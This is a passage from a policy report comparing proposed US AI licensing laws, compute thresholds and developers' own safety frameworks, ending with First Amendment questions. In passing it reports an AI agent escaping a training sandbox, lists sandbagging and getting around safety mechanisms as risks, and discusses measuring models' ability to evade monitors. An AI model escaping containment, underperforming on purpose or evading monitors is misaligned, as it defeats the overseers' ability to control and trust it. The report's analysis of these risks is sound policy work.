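At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, training would cost about $8 million for Model A and $330 million for Model B. Assume that the large company has earned more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion on AI in the past three years, and that nobody has yet found a dangerous capability in either model. Assume too that each proposal became law before training began, with its original thresholds. (The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft has a grandfather clause for existing systems, as Mowshowitz noted, so an older model might escape it.)

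| Proposal | Model A | Model B | Model C | Who could stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Nothing | Notice before training; an evaluation and a license before release | A license for open release, meant for low-risk models | The overseer, which the senators had not chosen |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Nothing | Safety and security standards during training; an evaluation and a notice before release | The same | The under secretary, after an optional review |
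| S. 2938, 2025 | Nothing | Take part in government testing and hand over materials on request | The same | Nobody, if the company takes part |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | Registration and monthly tests | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | The same permits, with a refusal likely | A panel of three judges |
| ControlAI's licenses | No license for the start-up | Training and compute licenses, and application licenses for products | The same, with a refusal likely | The regulator |
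| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Nothing | Transparency report, safety framework, registration, yearly audit and a licensed auditor (IVO) | The same, with a new report if the weights come out later | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |

A bill's penalties are a poor guide to how much power it gives officials. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, yet nobody could use the test results to keep Model B off the market. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agrees that the bill would not let the Energy Department regulate developers, but calls the duty to hand over information "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would grow into active regulation. The prediction is plausible, since the department would have to send Congress recommendations on licensing within a year. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new funding for the tests, whereas, according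 to the U.S. Senate text, S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million for its review office.

### The start-up's model

Only the Center for AI Policy's draft would give the start-up any duties, because its medium tier begins at 10^24 operations. On rented computers averaging 10^18 operations per second, Model A would take about 70 days to train, long enough for two monthly tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, after training that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the agency's list included an exam of that kind, a competently built Model A would probably pass the 80 percent mark. The start-up would then have to stop training and apply for the same permits as the large company. Until the agency updated the benchmark, requirements meant for exceptional small models would also apply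 to ordinary ones.

ControlAI's scheme would apply to Model A indirectly. A data center running at 10^18 operations per second is at ten times the threshold for a compute license, so the cloud provider would need one and would have to verify the start-up's identity. The start-up would also be subject to ControlAI's bans on certain capabilities, which apply to models of any size. If it used Model A to write training code for its next model, it might break the rule against AI that improves other AI.

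The FRONTIER Act would give large developers procedural protections that small developers would lack. It would make the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the House text applies this protection only to frontier models. If officials decided that the start-up's Model A was dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order, because the model is below the threshold. He could still try the export controls he used against Anthropic in June 2026, with no hearing and no 45-day limit.

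### The same model with open weights

The Romney framework is the only one of the six that ties its tiers to how widely a developer shares a model. The two Senate bills treat open release like any other deployment, so the company would have the same duties for Models B and C. S. 5616 has no waiting period, so the company could publish Model C's weights before a review ended.

The Center for AI Policy's draft would probably stop Model C before release, because an open-weight model can hardly meet its permit conditions. Open weights also pose a problem under ControlAI's brief, which makes a training license depend on a procedure for shutting down a model that becomes too dangerous. No such procedure works on a downloaded copy. In both cases the refusal would follow from general conditions rather than an explicit rule on open weights.

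Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model already on the market counts as a "substantial modification" only if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, under criteria the Under Secretary would write. If it does count, the company would owe a new transparency report, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by an IVO. If the criteria were narrow, the company might move from Model B to Model C with little more than a notice on its website.

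Open release also changes who has duties. Suppose a five-person firm downloads Model C and fine-tunes it to summarize hospital records. S. 5616 treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as its developer, so the firm would have to run the weapons evaluation before selling its product. S. 2938 would cover the firm if the changes were substantial. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, which probably makes the firm a frontier developer too, although the wording is ambiguous. The firm would have federal duties after spending a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning, while the start-up that spent $8 million on Model A would have none.

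The reason is that fine-tuning can remove a powerful model's safeguards, and Model C used forty times as much training compute as Model A. Congress could still spare the hospital firm by exempting modifications that leave the safeguards intact and add no dangerous capability, but someone would have to check that each modification qualifies.

### What sets the tier, and who can change it

| Proposal | What sorts the models | When duties begin | Who can move the thresholds | Is the top tier defined? |
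|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework | Compute and purpose, then judged risk | Before training | The overseer, perhaps | No |
| S. 5616 | Compute and purpose | During training | Congress | It has no tiers |
| S. 2938 | Compute | At the start of training | Congress | It has no tiers |
| Center for AI Policy draft | Compute, then test scores and judged risk | Before training | The administrator | Not for up to a year |
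| ControlAI's licenses | Compute, with bans based on capability | Before training | A board of experts | Partly, in loose terms |
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, then company size | At the start of training | The Under Secretary, but only upward | Yes, in dollars |

The FRONTIER Act has the only top tier that a company could identify from the statute alone, and it defines that tier by money. The proposals that try to define a top tier by danger either leave the definition to officials or use vague phrases like ControlAI's "general tasks". Better drafting would help only a little, because there is no agreed measure of danger. California's SB 53 also sorts developers by money, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Like the FRONTIER Act, it therefore leaves laboratories with no sales out of its top tier.

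The point at which duties begin matters most when a company uses a model only internally. Suppose the large company finishes Model B and spends a year using it only to write software. Under S. 5616, the company would have to follow the safety and security standards but would not need an evaluation. Under S. 2938, it would have to take part in testing. Three of the proposals would let officials stop the internal use. The Center for AI Policy's draft would do so through the training and weights permits, ControlAI's scheme through the training license, and the FRONTIER Act through an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act is usually the mildest of those three, but it gives officials more power over an internal model than either Senate bill does.

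If Model A turned out to be far more dangerous than expected from its compute, officials would have to wait for Congress to act under most of the federal designs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must report each year on whether to update the state's thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

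*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes the European Union's more direct solution. The European Commission can, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, place a model in the EU's higher class even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It could therefore include Model A without lowering the threshold for every other start-up. The developer would have to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but would not need permission to release it. An American statute could copy this power and limit it to models that had shown a specific dangerous capability.

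### How many models are above the thresholds?

In 2024, Smith and colleagues reported that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covered GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. These figures are estimates, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

If Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is right, that threshold now covers about as many models as the 10^25 threshold did in mid-2025. Making the threshold ten times higher has therefore delayed reaching that number by about a year and a half. A well-staffed regulator could still examine 30 models a year. For the 200 or more that Epoch AI projected for 2030, it would need either a higher threshold or a second test to pick out the models that deserve attention.

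### Why compute is losing its link with danger

Even as more models cross a compute threshold, dangerous ones can still fall below it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, did better on standard exams with less than a sixth as much. At that rate, the required compute halves about every eight months, which matches the estimate that MIRI gave Romney's office.

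At that rate, a developer could match Model B with fewer than 10^26 operations after about ten months, and with Model A's compute after about three and a half years. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so a start-up might need two to six years to match Model B with Model A's compute. Even at the slow end, a threshold that only Congress can change would probably fall behind.

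Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. The company later reported that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for V3. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 39 percent for V3 to 80 percent for R1. The FRONTIER Act closes a loophole by counting reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but an addition that small would rarely push a model past the threshold. The rule will matter more as developers devote a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning.

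No proposal clearly counts the computation that a model performs when people use it. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Model A could therefore reason through a problem for 100,000 tokens with 2 × 10^16 operations, and make a thousand such attempts with 2 × 10^19, about 1/300,000 of its training compute. But a thousand long attempts may solve a problem that one quick answer would not, especially when software can check the results, for example by testing whether an exploit works. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include resources for running a model, but its threshold depends on how a system "was trained", so a court would probably ignore later use.

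A small model can also learn from a large one. If the start-up trained Model A on millions of answers from Model B, Model A would gain some of Model B's skill without adding Model B's 2.4 × 10^26 operations to its own total. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Its emergency orders extend by default to later models trained largely on a restricted model's outputs. But an order against Model B would bind the start-up only if the start-up was knowingly working with the large company.

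A single dangerous output in a test may be weak evidence that a model belongs in a higher tier. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, a much weaker model could write the same exploit code.

### Compute as a first filter

Critics objected to compute thresholds well before most of this evidence existed. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led research at the nonprofit arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, pointed out that a small model with many users can affect society far more than a large experimental one. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took 10^26 operations.

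Horowitz's objection is weak against most of the six designs. A company with a cancer-curing model above the threshold would have to test it, report on it or apply for a license, and could then release it if the safeguards were adequate. The objection is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause all development above 10^25 operations whatever the model was for. Jernite's point is a good reason to regulate widely used products, but these proposals mainly aim to prevent catastrophes, and a model can contribute to one even if it has very few users.

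Hooker's criticism is harder to answer, and defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede part of it. Anthony Aguirre told KSL that the thresholds may not capture exactly what regulators want, but called compute "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, valued his threshold because it excluded models that developers had already released and tested for highly hazardous capabilities. His bill also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, which Model B would meet and Model A would not. Sexton, in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls training compute a workable proxy as long as definitions keep changing and focus on capabilities.

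Compute's main practical advantage is still that a developer knows it before training begins. Officials can check it against chip purchases and electricity use. Revenue is just as easy to check but has less to do with what a model can do, and test scores come later and are easier to manipulate. No other measure works as well for a duty that must begin before training, such as protecting weights against theft.

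How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. If the threshold triggers a report or a test and Model B proves harmless, the company has lost some time and money. If it triggers a ban, the same mistake could deprive the public of a useful product. LawAI endorsed the principle that different policies need different criteria for which models they cover in its comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). By that principle, the FRONTIER Act can reasonably use 10^26 operations to decide who must publish a transparency report. It has much less reason to use that number to decide whose models the Secretary may stop in an emergency, because by then officials have evidence about the model itself.

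## Comparison with developers' own safety levels

Most of the bills sort models by compute, while the largest developers follow their own policies and sort their models by what they can do in tests. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, followed by OpenAI late that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that such policies have served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

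### Anthropic's levels, before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original policy contained AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. ASL-2 described the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks did, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level required safeguards, and if Anthropic could not put them in place in time, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

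The revision of February 24, 2026 took this ladder apart. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version dates from July 8, lists four capabilities that call for more protection. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do:

| A model that can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
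| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous by using the model or stealing its weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply equally strong protections to more kinds of use | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
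| Plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, because people rely on it and give it sensitive access | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong case that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, test alignment, and fund unusual security projects | Make a case that covers state-backed thieves and the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

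The ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted customers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and controls against theft of model weights. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for these safeguards, but it no longer bases its recommendations on numbered levels.

The last threshold is the most precise. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible reason. Because progress compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. If better hardware and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, two years of progress in one year would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

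The other thresholds are far more open to dispute. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It instead asks developers for a "strong argument", and acknowledges that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. Anthropic judges its own arguments, but it publishes them in regular Risk Reports and aims to have outside experts review these reports, with at least one disinterested reviewer for models at the last threshold.

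### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three "tracked" categories. In the version of its framework from April 2025, they are roughly as follows:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
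| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Sustains progress at about five times the 2024 pace, or does research better than human scientists |

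OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to withhold a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

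OpenAI sets no such thresholds for a further set of "research" categories because it considers the risks or the tests too poorly understood. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these categories include autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and getting around safety mechanisms. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have let officials refuse a permit over much the same dangers. OpenAI's caution about the tests is reasonable, but it leaves the company with the fewest duties on the risks that are least understood.

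*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The critique also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI may have had good safeguards by then, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether they were good enough.

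OpenAI has since added more checks. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reported that on November 18 the company published a new framework for managing safety throughout a frontier model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases and reviews when a model moves from research to staff use and again when it moves to release. These reviews resemble the separate permits in the Center for AI Policy's draft, except that OpenAI conducts them itself.

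### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google DeepMind's policy, which uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model could cause severe harm if the developer took no further precautions. The CCLs cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for misalignment and AI research. Google DeepMind measures security on a numbered scale and asks for more protection of model weights at more dangerous levels. The company tests models early so it can act before they reach a CCL.

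The main requirement for release is a safety case. A designated internal body must review and approve one before any model goes into broad use, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the most advanced levels for AI research.

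In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed these levels and a stricter security standard. But it called the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relied on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

### How the levels differ from the proposed laws

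| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Proposed laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tested capability | Tested capability | Tested capability | Mostly compute, sometimes with test scores or company size |
| What has a tier | The model | The model | The model | The model, or the developer in the FRONTIER Act |
| Safeguards | One fixed package; otherwise a case-by-case argument | Case by case, against general standards | Security on a fixed scale; a safety case for release | From case-by-case review (S. 5616) to scored permit conditions (Center for AI Policy, 2024) |
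| Who decides | The company, with some outside review | Company leaders | An internal body | Officials, where the law lets them refuse |
| Safeguards not ready | No automatic pause | No release at High, though OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival does worse | No broad release | Officials may refuse a permit or forbid release; under S. 2938, release goes ahead |

The companies' safety levels have a better trigger than the bills' compute threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. The threshold in both Senate bills and the FRONTIER Act would have missed them. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish attributed many recent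 gains to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that McCandlish said "most", so the largest Claude models may still be above 10^26. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, but the company would not have to produce a transparency report on its smaller models, however capable they are.

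Under a capability trigger, however, a company that runs the test, interprets the result and sells the model has a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short of the trigger. A statute could use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what safeguards they need. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft came closest to this approach.

The companies' policies also cover internal use of models more broadly than S. 5616 does. All three treat a model that speeds up AI research as a danger in itself, even if only employees use it. S. 5616 would not have let the under secretary require a test for that ability or forbid internal use.

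The proposed laws are clearly stronger than developers' own safety levels on who can refuse a release. If S. 5616 had been in force in August 2026 and had covered Astra, the under secretary could have reviewed the evidence on hacking and prohibited the release. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, OpenAI would have needed a panel's approval. Instead, OpenAI's own leaders weighed the danger against a launch worth a great deal to the company.

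### The undefined top tiers of 2024

When the Center for AI Policy announced its model law in April 2024, Anthropic's first policy was still in force. Both had four steps, and their authors had stopped at about the same point:

| Center for AI Policy draft | Anthropic's levels at that time |
|---|---|
| Low concern: major security risks unlikely | ASL-1: no meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program |
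| Medium concern: a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability | ASL-2: early signs of dangerous capabilities, but no more useful than a search engine |
| High concern: at least one dangerous capability, or near the frontier | ASL-3: substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse, or limited autonomy |
| Extremely high concern: the agency would write a definition within 12 months | ASL-4 and above: Anthropic would write a definition later |

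The rows match only loosely because the Center's draft put every model near the frontier in its high tier, while Anthropic would have put many of them in ASL-2. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's announcement of the February revision, confirms that the original policy defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail.

The Center and Anthropic could give the same reason for leaving the top of their scales undefined. In 2024 nobody had experience with models at that level, so any definition would have been partly a guess. The Center's draft gave an agency a deadline for defining it and, through the permits for high-concern systems, the power to forbid deployment in the meantime. Anthropic had only its promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise before it had defined all its levels, and it now asks for arguments instead of the remaining levels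 it had planned to write.

### Which promises the companies loosened

OpenAI made its main retreat on April 15, 2025, when it reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. Any adjustment would require OpenAI to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than its rival's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and moved it to its ordinary product rules.

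Anthropic made a smaller change the next month, excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It did so eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, and that timing invites suspicion even if the change was sensible.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to end its promise to pause was much more important. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more fully that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now promises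 to follow some of its own industry recommendations only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Critics saw this as more than a revision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. They had good reason to be angry, since people had joined the company, praised it and argued against regulation partly because it had promised to stop if necessary. A promise to stop gives very little protection if it lapses once stopping becomes expensive.

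Google DeepMind has made no retreat as clear as these, but it also acknowledges that its security measures will be fully beneficial only if the whole industry adopts them.

The companies have kept some promises and occasionally done more than they promised. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding more serious jailbreaks of its weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty program could. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, though Anthropic assessed this itself. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to keep it isolated. On November 30, nine months after it dropped its duty to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic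 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks. The companies are evidently willing to slow down at times, but they decide when and for how long, and can change their minds.

### Does this record show a need for law?

Anthropic's explanation is close to an argument for a license. Anthropic believes that developers should have to show third parties that their systems are safe, and that the third parties should decide which developers must do this and whether their arguments are adequate. If a developer could not release its model after they rejected its argument, this would be a license under the test used throughout this report. OpenAI's loophole also supports the case for a license, since both companies weakened their promises out of concern about less careful rivals. A law that bound every American developer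 would remove much of that excuse, though not the part that concerns Chinese developers.

Anthropic's own revisions support the opposing argument, that a statute would have frozen levels that later needed to change. The company put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If Congress had copied the levels of September 2023 into law, companies would still have to classify their models by a scheme that Anthropic has abandoned. The compute threshold is a stronger example. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and within a year it was recommending a tenth of that. S. 2938 would require Congress to approve such a change, and the FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary make it at all.

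But the argument is a better case for flexible law than for no law. Congress could require adequate safeguards and leave the thresholds to an agency, as the Center for AI Policy's draft and ARI's blueprint do. The FRONTIER Act would let companies revise their own frameworks if they published a justification, which preserves flexibility but also lets them weaken their promises.

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds because it had learned more about models, and any regulator would want to do the same. But the need for revision does not excuse the most important change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because keeping it might have put the company at a disadvantage. A statute that held every developer to that promise would have done what Anthropic originally said it wanted.

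### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed new safety levels for the whole industry. Laboratories should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and could loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and gives this belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes.

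A tiered system needs a measure for ranking models. OpenAI favors perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this about a week earlier. In September he had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

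To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, because it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later.

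Perplexity has some advantages over compute as a trigger. It accounts for better algorithms, so a developer that achieved the same quality of prediction with a tenth of the operations would reach the same limit. It is also a single number that a developer can track during pretraining.

The proposal lacks nearly everything else a law would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that publicly accepts limits makes it easier for legislators to impose them. But without someone who can reject a developer's evidence, each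 company would again decide for itself when it was ready for the next step.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He then listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

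The first is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
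| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the laboratories had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Although a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, a higher loss is no evidence that it is harmless.

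Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explained that a company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The Center for AI Policy's draft would have made this kind of cheating on its benchmarks a crime, which a voluntary agreement cannot do.

Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

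The first objection does not fully apply, since Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". The other two are harder to answer. Loss limits would also be difficult to apply across companies, because each company measures loss on its own texts and in its own units. A loss of 0.89 at OpenAI can't be compared with a loss at Anthropic. A common limit would require a common test, on text that no company had used for training, and somebody trustworthy to keep it secret.

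Kaplan would measure three things in addition to loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. The last two measures address loss of control, but they are harder to quantify, so his plan would give the auditors more discretion than a limit on perplexity would.

He linked these measures to a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed on November 30. Amodei wants the law to keep a significantly more capable model out of research on future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and to let a regulator extend the period. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban any model that could automate such research. Amodei would only delay its use so that people could study the model first, but someone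 would still have to decide what to do if they were not satisfied when the period ended.

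## Whether courts would uphold a license to release a model

No American court has ruled on a law requiring permission to release an AI model, because no such law exists. A developer that challenged one could argue that it censors speech, that Congress gave an agency too much power, or that the agency decided unfairly. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) examines these arguments and concludes that a carefully drafted license could survive them. He wrote the paper on a fellowship with a supervisor from MIRI, which calls it a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. His main conclusion is well supported, although he reads a few cases too generously.

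### Permission as a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

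A license lets people speak once an official agrees, which Mark calls an administrative prior restraint. The Supreme Court has set out conditions for such schemes, mostly in cases about film censorship and city permits:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Mark is only partly right when he adds that a law needs none of these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content. In the 2002 case he cites, about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge review their decisions.

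An outright ban would be harder to defend in court than a license requirement, because no developer could qualify for permission. The Sanders-Casar bill is therefore more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the licensing proposals, at least if a court decides that building a model is a form of speech.

### Is a model speech?

The best-known case on software has no legal force. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the code and his paper about it. Bernstein sued and won in two courts. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the appeals court compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. The court then withdrew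 its opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled before the rehearing.

Two later rulings still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

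Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment does not protect model weights, because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read and they mainly serve to instruct a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats distributing weights as conduct. Mark agrees about the weights but thinks the First Amendment probably protects the training code, which people write and discuss.

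Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that the law protects what a disc encodes, though nobody can read its etchings either. He compares a language model to an anthology, whose editors choose what goes in. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so the choice of training data conveys a point of view. But the comparison fits the newest models less well, because they can also operate computers, including to break into other systems.

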